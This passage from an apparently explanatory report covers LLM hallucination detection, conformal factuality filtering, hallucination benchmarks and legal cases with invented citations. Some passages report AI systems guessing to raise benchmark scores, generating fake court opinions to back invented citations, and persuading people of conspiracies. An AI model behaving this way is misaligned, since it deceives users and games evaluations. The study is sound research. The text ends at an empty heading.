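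| Errors among accepted answers | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 146 of 389 (38%) |

With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of flags that are right is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In SelfCheckGPT's test biographies, 73% of sentences are non-factual. At that rate, almost every flag is correct, but more than a third of the accepted answers are still wrong. When only 5% of answers are hallucinated, the accepted answers are fairly safe, but seven in ten flags are false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct at this lower rate, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4% without missing more hallucinations.

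### Selective answering

A system that answers only when the detection score is below a threshold, and otherwise declines, trades coverage for accuracy. In the seven-answer example used earlier to explain AUROC, the hallucinated answers scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the correct ones scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The system declines the most suspicious answers, those with the highest scores, first.

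| Answered | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% |

Plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered gives a risk-coverage curve. The error rate usually falls as the system declines more questions, but it can rise for a step, as it does here when the system declines the correct answer that scored 0.7. Repeated errors can raise it more. If the answer that scored 0.1 were also wrong, the system would still give it after declining the other six, and the error rate would be 100%.

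Even a perfect detector has to decline a minimum share of questions to reach a target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum for a base error rate μ and a target α below it:

share declined ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

The best possible system declines only wrong answers. To reduce the error rate among the answers it still gives to 25%, it would have to decline at least 24% of the seven answers, or two answers. The detector in the table has to decline three because one of them is a false alarm. Kotte tested open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA, where they got 44% of the questions wrong on average. To reach a 10% error rate, they would have to decline at least 38% of the questions. On Natural Questions, where 80% of the answers were wrong, they would have to decline at least 78% to reach the same rate.

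A threshold that met the target on a labelled sample may have done so by luck, so Kotte adds a safety margin. In the simplest version, the observed error rate plus √(log(2/δ) / (2n)) must not exceed the target, where n is the number of answers above the confidence threshold and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee is false. With δ at 10%, the margin is 12 points for 100 answers and 4 points for 1,000, so 100 answers are too few to certify a 10% error rate even if all of them are correct. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the simplest margin certified 51 and the best of the tighter margins certified 80.

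Kotte then applied thresholds from one dataset to another whose base error rate was above the target. The system missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not help, but the published update rule responds to too many errors by lowering the confidence required to answer, which lets more answers through. The result is therefore weak evidence against adjustable thresholds in general.

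### Removing claims with a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove doubtful claims from an answer and keep the rest, so one doubtful date does not require withholding a whole biography. They limit how often a false claim remains by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold by ranking labelled examples.

The operator collects a calibration set of questions like those users will ask. The model answers them, a program splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, and people label the claims as true or false. For each answer, the program records the highest score of any false claim, since a filter has to remove every claim with that score or lower to leave only true claims. It sorts the n recorded scores in ascending order and uses the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the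 threshold, where α is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose nine calibration answers have the values 0, 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, where 0 means that the answer contained no false claim. For an α of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth value is 0.70, so the filter removes every claim that scores 0.70 or less. In the earlier answer about Marie Curie, it would remove the wrong date for the Chemistry prize if that claim scored 0.60. It would also remove her birthplace, which is correct, if that claim scored 0.65.

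The guarantee for a new answer is

1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The guarantee holds because the new answer's value is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the other nine. In eight of those places it is no higher than 0.70, so the filter removes every false claim. This requires the new question and the calibration questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same users. The upper limit also assumes that no two values are equal. Even random scores would give the same guarantee, but the filter would have to delete far more true claims to meet it.

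Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelled the claims themselves. Their best practical score came from comparing each claim with five more answers, much as SelfCheckGPT does. On biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, while the filter kept around half of the claims. The share rose by about 15 points on both Natural Questions, where the filter removed a quarter of the claims, and mathematics, where it removed a tenth. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept claims about his newspaper career, books and teaching.

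The 80% is an average over questions. If three quarters of the questions concern famous people and 90% of those answers are free of errors, the target is met even if the figure for obscure people is 50%. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other, the results had a standard deviation of about 9 points, although some of that comes from the small test halves. The guarantee also assumes that the language model adds nothing when it joins the remaining claims into readable text.

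Later methods mainly try to keep more of the answer or make the guarantee hold more evenly across questions. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each group of questions, such as types of medical question, so the guarantee holds within each group. The method also scores claims jointly. It multiplies their estimated probabilities of being true, starting with the most probable claim, and stops before the product falls below the threshold. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50, so a threshold of 0.80 keeps three claims. Noh and colleagues report that this retains substantially more true claims than earlier conformal methods, but each group needs its own labelled examples, and small groups get stricter thresholds.

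*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the scores to each prompt instead. This keeps the average guarantee and makes results more consistent across prompts, but it doesn't guarantee a fixed rate for each prompt. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates how the model samples its answers rather than filtering claims, because claims often depend on one another and deleting some can leave an answer incomplete or unhelpful.

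### When the guarantee fails

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measured how often answers had anything left after filtering. It found that strict targets left many answers empty or nearly so, even though the models had a reference text sufficient to answer the question.

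They then deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption. When they used Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 claims to set the threshold for Qwen3 4B's answers, factuality could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. An operator who switches to a new model but keeps the old calibration data breaks the assumption in the same way. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible falsehoods, and factuality dropped sharply. Adding such falsehoods to the calibration set restored factuality if they were at least as common there as in the test data, but many more answers came back empty.

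The guarantee can fail when the settings used to run the model differ from those used in calibration, even if the questions and the model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions, where the conformal method returns a set of options that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. They ran the models at a temperature of 0.5 with weights compressed to 4 bits. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam, the sets contained the correct option 90.2% of the time when calibration used the same settings. When calibration used other temperatures or levels of compression, the average was 63.9% and the worst case was 50.8%. A low temperature shifts probability towards the model's top-ranked option, so if that option is wrong, the correct one may fall below a threshold set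 at a higher temperature.

A claim filter that uses token probabilities or repeated samples faces the same risk, because its scores also change with the settings, although these tests did not cover claim filtering. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calibrate under every setting the operator might use and adopt the most cautious threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger. To handle changes in the questions, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new prompts, which can work only if the calibration set contains such examples.

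### Whether people catch the errors

Sending a flagged answer to a person helps only if that person can tell whether it is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements meant to fool others. One group saw only the claim. Three other groups also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation GPT-3.5 wrote from those paragraphs, or both. A fifth group saw the model argue for and against the claim.

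Accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. Reading the paragraphs took 2.5 minutes per claim, and reading the explanation took 1.0 minute. The table separates the claims by whether the verdict in the model's explanation was correct.

| What participants saw | Accuracy, explanation right | Accuracy, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
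| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help at all. The explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims and the participants on 74%, so someone who accepted every explanation would have done at least as well. Many participants wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself, but explanations from a more fluent model may not contain such contradictions.

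The exact figures are uncertain because each group had 16 people and the model dates from 2023. But newer models can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model told to argue for or against it. The models arguing for the conspiracy substantially increased belief in it, though correcting participants afterwards reversed the effect. Participants also rated these models as more informative than those arguing against the conspiracy. Unlike a chatbot that hallucinates, these models were told to persuade, but the ratings show that readers can find a misleading answer informative.

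*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as depending on a model more than its abilities justify. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks for it in the logs of 77 people who used a model that had been given plausible falsehoods. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the people who relied on the model most would often copy whole paragraphs and skip the initial reading of the task. Some hesitated over a falsehood and then accepted it.

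The evidence on warnings is thinner. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also cites a randomised trial that, according to its title, found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. Readers cannot use a notice attached to every answer to decide which one to doubt, so even if such notices fail, a flag on a particular sentence could still be useful.

Si and colleagues found that showing both sides reduced over-reliance but made people less accurate when the original explanation was right. They suggest showing the explanation when it is likely to be right and the paragraphs when it is not. By their figures, a perfect detector making this choice would raise accuracy to about 80%.

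These results give a rough idea of what review would achieve for the 135 flags in the 5% example. At 2.5 minutes each, the flags take nearly six hours to check, compared with 42 hours for all 1,000 answers. If reviewers are right 73% of the time, they catch 29 of the 40 flagged hallucinations and approve the other 11, along with 69 of the 95 correct answers that were flagged. Users then receive 945 answers, of which 2.2% are wrong. If the system instead declined every flagged answer, users would receive 865 answers, of which 1.2% would be wrong, and no review time would be needed.

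## Measuring how often a model hallucinates

A detector scores a single answer so that someone can decide what to do with it. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its output that is false or unsupported across a set of questions. A company choosing between two chatbots needs this rate, but readers can't use it to identify which answers are wrong. Evaluators can measure a rate with a less accurate judge than they would need to check single answers, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims partly cancel out, as they did in the FActScore tests.

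### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 40. The 10 wrong answers are 10% of all questions, 16.7% of the 60 questions it attempted, and 20% of the 50 responses that were not correct. Any of these percentages could be reported as the model's hallucination rate.

The share of all questions shows how often a user will meet a false answer. The share of attempts shows how far to trust an answer the model gives. The share of non-correct responses shows how often the model bluffs when it does not have the right answer. The table adds two more invented models to show how the choice of measure can change the models' ranking.

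| Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of non-correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 10% | 16.7% | 20% |
| 80 | 15 | 5 | 15% | 15.8% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 1% | 50% | 1% |

The model with 80 right answers scores worst in two columns and best in the other. The model that declines nearly every question looks excellent unless the evaluator counts only the questions it attempts, because half of those answers are false.

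The share of non-correct responses that are wrong rather than declined can also rise when a model improves. If the model in the top row learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it has 70 right, 10 wrong and 20 declined. It makes the same number of errors, but the share rises from 20% to 33%. For long answers, the hallucination rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts claims or whole answers, as in the earlier example of the revenue summary.

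### Why training produces falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect a model's error rate to a simpler task, that of telling true statements from false ones. They call the task Is-It-Valid. Half of the examples are true statements drawn from the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and rejects it otherwise. The probability that the model generates a falsehood then satisfies

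error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration at the single threshold 1/|E|. It is the gap between how often the model assigns a probability above that threshold to training text and how often it does so to its own output.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply that the model generates falsehoods. If it accepts a tenth of the falsehoods, each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates them at least a tenth of the time. If it rejects a tenth of the true examples, then a tenth of the training text lies below the threshold, and so does about a tenth of the model's output if δ is small. Nearly all of that output must be false, because there are few true statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The factor of 2 appears because each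 kind of example makes up only half of the test.

For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. If the classifier misjudges 10% of the examples and δ is one percentage point, the model must generate false birthdays at least 18.7% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. If the model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, rescaling its probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to reduce δ.

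The paper gives a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The rule builds on an estimator by Alan Turing, which uses the items seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are of people who appear only once, about 20% of further mentions would be of people who have not appeared at all. A calibrated model assigns about that much probability to unseen birthdays and has to guess the dates.

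The exact theorem is weaker than the rule of thumb because it subtracts several terms, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. That term is about 12 percentage points when N is a million and 1.5 when N is 100 million, so the rule is a good approximation only for very large collections of facts.

Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could look up answers to a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for sums and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of the training text. Their bound applies to base models, and later training can break the calibration that the bound requires.

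The bound also assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text repeats popular misconceptions, which a model can learn, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to be higher. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, counts anything the source of the documents could produce as a "fact", whether or not it is true. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it generates a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one.

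Some errors have causes other than missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. DeepSeek-V3's errors may come partly from tokenization, because the model receives the word as chunks such as "D/EEP/SEE/K" rather than as individual letters.

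### Why guessing pays on most tests

Developers train models further after pretraining, often to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including the science exam GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

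Suppose a careful model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest. A second model has the same knowledge but guesses at the other 50 and gets five of them right. The second model scores higher on accuracy, 55% to 50%, even though it gave 45 wrong answers and the careful model gave none.

Their proposal is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model with a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

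*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Multiplying out gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering therefore pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, which does not match its own formula.)

With a target of 50%, the guessing model's score drops to 55 − 45 = 10, while the careful model's score stays at 50. With a target of 75%, the guessing model's score drops to 55 − 135 = −80.

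Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, and some hallucination tests do too. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to tell the model the confidence target and to add the penalty to the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on. An evaluator could then set several targets and check whether the model declines to answer more often as the target rises.

The incentive is real, but the paper does not establish how much of today's hallucination it causes. It offers a proof about the best strategy for a test-taker and a review of scoring rules, but no experiment in which a developer changes the scoring and trains a model on it. How well a penalty works also depends on how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 97% sure Sydney is Australia's capital will give that wrong answer under any of the three targets above.

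Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm a mistake does, but that harm differs between users and applications, so any target is somewhat arbitrary. Right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories for a long biography with one wrong date, or for an answer that hedges. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises a model's score when the search finds nothing useful.

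### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, runs a benchmark that already penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, taken from academic and industry sources. Its main score amounts to the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. The penalty for a wrong answer is the one that Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence target of 50%.

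The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that only four of 40 models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, mainly because it answered more questions correctly. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the strong scores of Anthropic's models to low hallucination rates and those of OpenAI's and xAI's models to higher accuracy. Models can therefore reach similar net scores with quite different accuracy and hallucination rates.

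The company reports a separate hallucination rate as well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version from October 2026, defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

so the denominator is all the responses that were not correct. The new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original, which means that a fall between versions does not indicate a worse model.

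At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 70% |

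Fable answered more questions correctly than Carbon. When Fable did not give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one, while Carbon usually declined to answer. Users who can check answers might reasonably prefer Fable, but Carbon would be safer for those who cannot.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score. Because it gave so few wrong answers, its place outside the top three means it got at most about 48% of the questions right. Models with far less knowledge can also have low rates. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a rate of 1% on the older version for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

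The news article *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) may have confused Carbon with Argon. It reports a rate of 4.2% for Carbon, which it describes as unreleased, and dates the result to 7 November. About a week earlier, Artificial Analysis's own leaderboard had shown 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. The article also calls 4.2% the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, which fits Argon. Unless Artificial Analysis confirms the 4.2% figure, 11% is the better figure for Carbon.

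According to the same article, Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions. In the April 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, one version of Grok 4.20 had a 22% hallucination rate, but this was the share of its non-correct responses that were hallucinations, so the share of all questions must have been lower.

AA-Omniscience also partly achieves the reform that Kalai and colleagues want, because it counts towards a mainstream ranking. In its general Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. For the model with 50 right answers, 10 wrong and 40 declined, replacing one refusal with a guess would raise the combined score on average only if the guess had at least a 56% chance of being right. However, that break-even point changes with the model's other answers. Kalai and colleagues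 recommend stating a fixed confidence target in the question, which the ranking does not do.

### HalluHard

Short factual questions have become too easy for models that can search the web. SimpleQA, a widely used benchmark, asks questions with a single indisputable answer that should not change over time. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. An estimated 3% or so of the benchmark's entries contain errors, so models have little room left to improve on it.

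Fan and colleagues built a test from 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The tested model answers under instructions to cite a source for its factual claims. Another language model reads the conversation and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

In the first three fields, a program samples five claims from each response, looks for the cited source and reads its full text where possible, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist as cited or does not support what the model attributes to it. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that are hallucinated. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of these fields, or up to 1,500 claims per field and model.

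Programming needs a different measure, because a function that looks invented may have been defined earlier in the same response. The judge reads the whole response and fails it if it installs, imports or calls anything that does not exist. The hallucination rate is the share of the 600 responses that fail.

The table shows the rates for two of the strongest models, with and without web search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search |
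|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate, but its effect varied by field. The effect was very large for research papers and medical guidelines, but negligible for Opus on programming and for GPT-5.2 on legal cases. The averages need careful interpretation because they combine a rate per claim in three fields with a rate per response in the fourth.

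Search reduced bad references by a larger proportion than unsupported content. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference by 82%, from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source did not support by 65%, from 83.9% to 29.5%. The gap was wider for GPT-5.2, with bad references falling 77% (28.1% to 6.4%) and unsupported content only 30% (73.8% to 51.6%). In percentage points, unsupported content fell at least as much as bad references for both models, because it was much more common without search. Fan and colleagues suggest that models could often find a paper but not open the PDF, so they filled in the details themselves.

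In these rates, a true claim counts as a failure if the cited paper does not contain it, and without search a model has to cite sources from memory. The 60% for Opus is better understood as a measure of how often its citations can't be relied on to support its claims, not as the share of its statements that are false. Unreliable citations matter a great deal to a lawyer or a researcher, and less to someone who asks a general question and wants no references.

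The automatic judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 research claims by hand. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the content verdicts, where the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The gaps between the strongest and weakest models are much larger than these disagreements, but the judge's errors could account for a difference of two or three points between models ranked next to each other.

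On legal, research and medical questions, models tended to hallucinate more in later turns, partly because they repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. In programming, the rate fell as conversations moved from building something to fixing one function. Reasoning usually lowered the rate, but more reasoning did not always lower it further. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low reasoning, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. The reasoning setting made almost no difference for Opus 4.5.

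Fan and colleagues ran a side experiment that bears on the theory of Kalai and colleagues. They asked models short questions about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models declined more often when the item was invented and tended to guess when it was obscure. The researchers' explanation is that an obscure paper leaves some trace in the training data, so a guess has a chance of being right, and ordinary scoring rewards guessing in that case. The experiment is consistent with that account but does not test it, because none of the models had trained under a different scoring rule.

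### Developers' own figures

Developers publish hallucination rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. These figures are self-reported, and the company chooses the questions, the settings and usually the judge. According to Fan and colleagues, OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports a rate as low as about 1%, even without web browsing, on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers.

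In HalluHard, also without search, GPT-5's hallucination rate averaged 71.8%, or 64.8% with reasoning. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks test different things. LongFact mostly covers topics that are well documented on the web, and its evaluator checks whether search results support each claim. HalluHard covers specialised material over three turns and checks every claim against the source the model cited. OpenAI's figure fairly indicates how GPT-5 handles familiar subjects, but it would badly mislead someone planning to use the model for legal citations.

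Self-reported rates are most useful for comparing versions of a model that the same company tested in the same way. Two companies' rates are comparable only if both used the same questions, search settings, judge and denominator, and both reported the share of questions their model declined. Without that share, a reader cannot tell whether a lower rate comes from better knowledge or from more refusals.

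## Harm from undetected errors and who answers for it

A hallucination rate does not measure how much harm the errors do, because a false answer may do none if the reader notices it or never acts on it. The best-documented harm comes from court filings, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation and judges explain in writing what went wrong. Court decisions also show whether responsibility for an error falls on the user who relied on it, the deployer (the organisation that offered the chatbot) or the developer that built the model.

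### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight, according to *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the order that later sanctioned his lawyers. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, his lawyers used ChatGPT for their legal research. Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the court and Avianca's lawyers questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers stood by them and filed purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

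Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Castel based the penalty on bad faith, not on the use of ChatGPT. The lawyers had failed to check their filing and then defended the invented cases when they should have withdrawn them. OpenAI was not a party, so the responsibility fell entirely on the users.

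Looking up the six decisions in a case-law database would have exposed them as invented. Repeated sampling might also have worked, since a model that invents a case can produce a different name each time, but nobody tested this. Asking ChatGPT for copies of the decisions failed as a check because the invented citations were already in the conversation, and the model generated opinions to match them.

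A lookup would not have caught every error. Charlotin's entry for the case lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law. Finding a misrepresentation requires comparing the filing with the text of a real decision, which is the faithfulness test described earlier. A state court rule from 2026, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), covers both problems by requiring verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited".

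In other cases, the lawyer's mistake has harmed the client. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer kept filing false citations after the court had warned him. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost without a decision on the merits. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the problem.

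That lawyer had put his brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. A Louisiana lawyer also relied on a language model to fix a language model's errors, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). After a law clerk found fabricated quotations in his first draft, the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result unread. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

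Deleting the invented cases is not enough either. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes an Oregon case in which lawyers removed the fake citations but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up. The penalties and fee awards came to $110,204.38, the largest total for a US lawyer in Charlotin's database. Software that removes bad references would leave the same problem unless it also checked the claims attached to them.

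Research tools built for lawyers reduce the risk but don't remove it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Newer versions may do better. In April 2026, however, a US appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. The case involved a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel.

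A detector's score adds little for citations because looking up a case is so cheap. If a lookup costs $2 and an invented case costs $3,000, then by the calculation used earlier for human review, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above about 0.07%. A lawyer should therefore check every citation, not just the ones a detector flags.

### What the court database counts

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill. The total had been 1,455 on 17 May, so it grew by about five cases a day, though some of the additions may be older decisions that were found late. AFP's article gives a total of 1,600 cases from 35 countries, with 1,116 in the United States, so a figure of about 1,600 from mid-2026 is a worldwide count.

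An entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Most involve invented citations, but some involve other AI-generated arguments. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations of hallucination, but he includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He calls including them a judgment call.

The total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill downloaded the data and found that 885 of the US entries concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of those 587, and others ended with a warning or a fine. Among the 158 entries with a fine or fee award of more than $1, the median was $3,000.

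The number of US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Over that period, more lawyers were using AI, and judges and opponents were learning to look for invented cases. The counts can't show how much of the rise came from each, and they exclude errors that nobody noticed. No one knows how many filings written with AI contain no errors, so the database can't be used to calculate a hallucination rate.

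The same gap weakens a claim in AFP's article that specialised legal tools appear more reliable than general chatbots. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Nobody can tell from these numbers which tool makes more mistakes without knowing how many lawyers use each one.

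### Customers and patients

A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about fares is in a weaker position than a lawyer. The customer has no professional duty to check the answer and may reasonably expect the airline to know its own rules. *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (2026), a set of notes for a talk, summarises *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot told a grieving customer about a policy that did not exist. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay damages.

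Air Canada, as the deployer, had to answer for the chatbot's error and was also well placed to prevent it. The airline had its policies on file, so a program could have checked the reply against them before the customer saw it. A groundedness classifier should flag a refund rule that appears nowhere in the airline's documents, even if the chatbot states that rule every time.

Medical errors are harder to count because no opposing lawyer checks a patient's notes for mistakes. In May 2026, the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported on an audit of AI note-taking tools for doctors in Ontario, in an item reposted under home.social's *#aihallucinations*. The audit found hallucinations and incorrect and incomplete information. These errors surfaced during a provincial procurement process, so they show what the tools can get wrong but don't establish that a patient was harmed. They also don't establish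 whether a doctor, a hospital or a developer would be liable for an injury.

A detector could compare each statement in such a note with a transcript of the consultation, but the transcript may also contain invented words. *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* lists this as a separate danger, citing OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper as the example. If the transcription software adds a drug that nobody mentioned, a note that repeats it matches the transcript and passes the check. Finding the error requires the original recording or someone who was present at the consultation.

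### A false accusation that the reader did not believe

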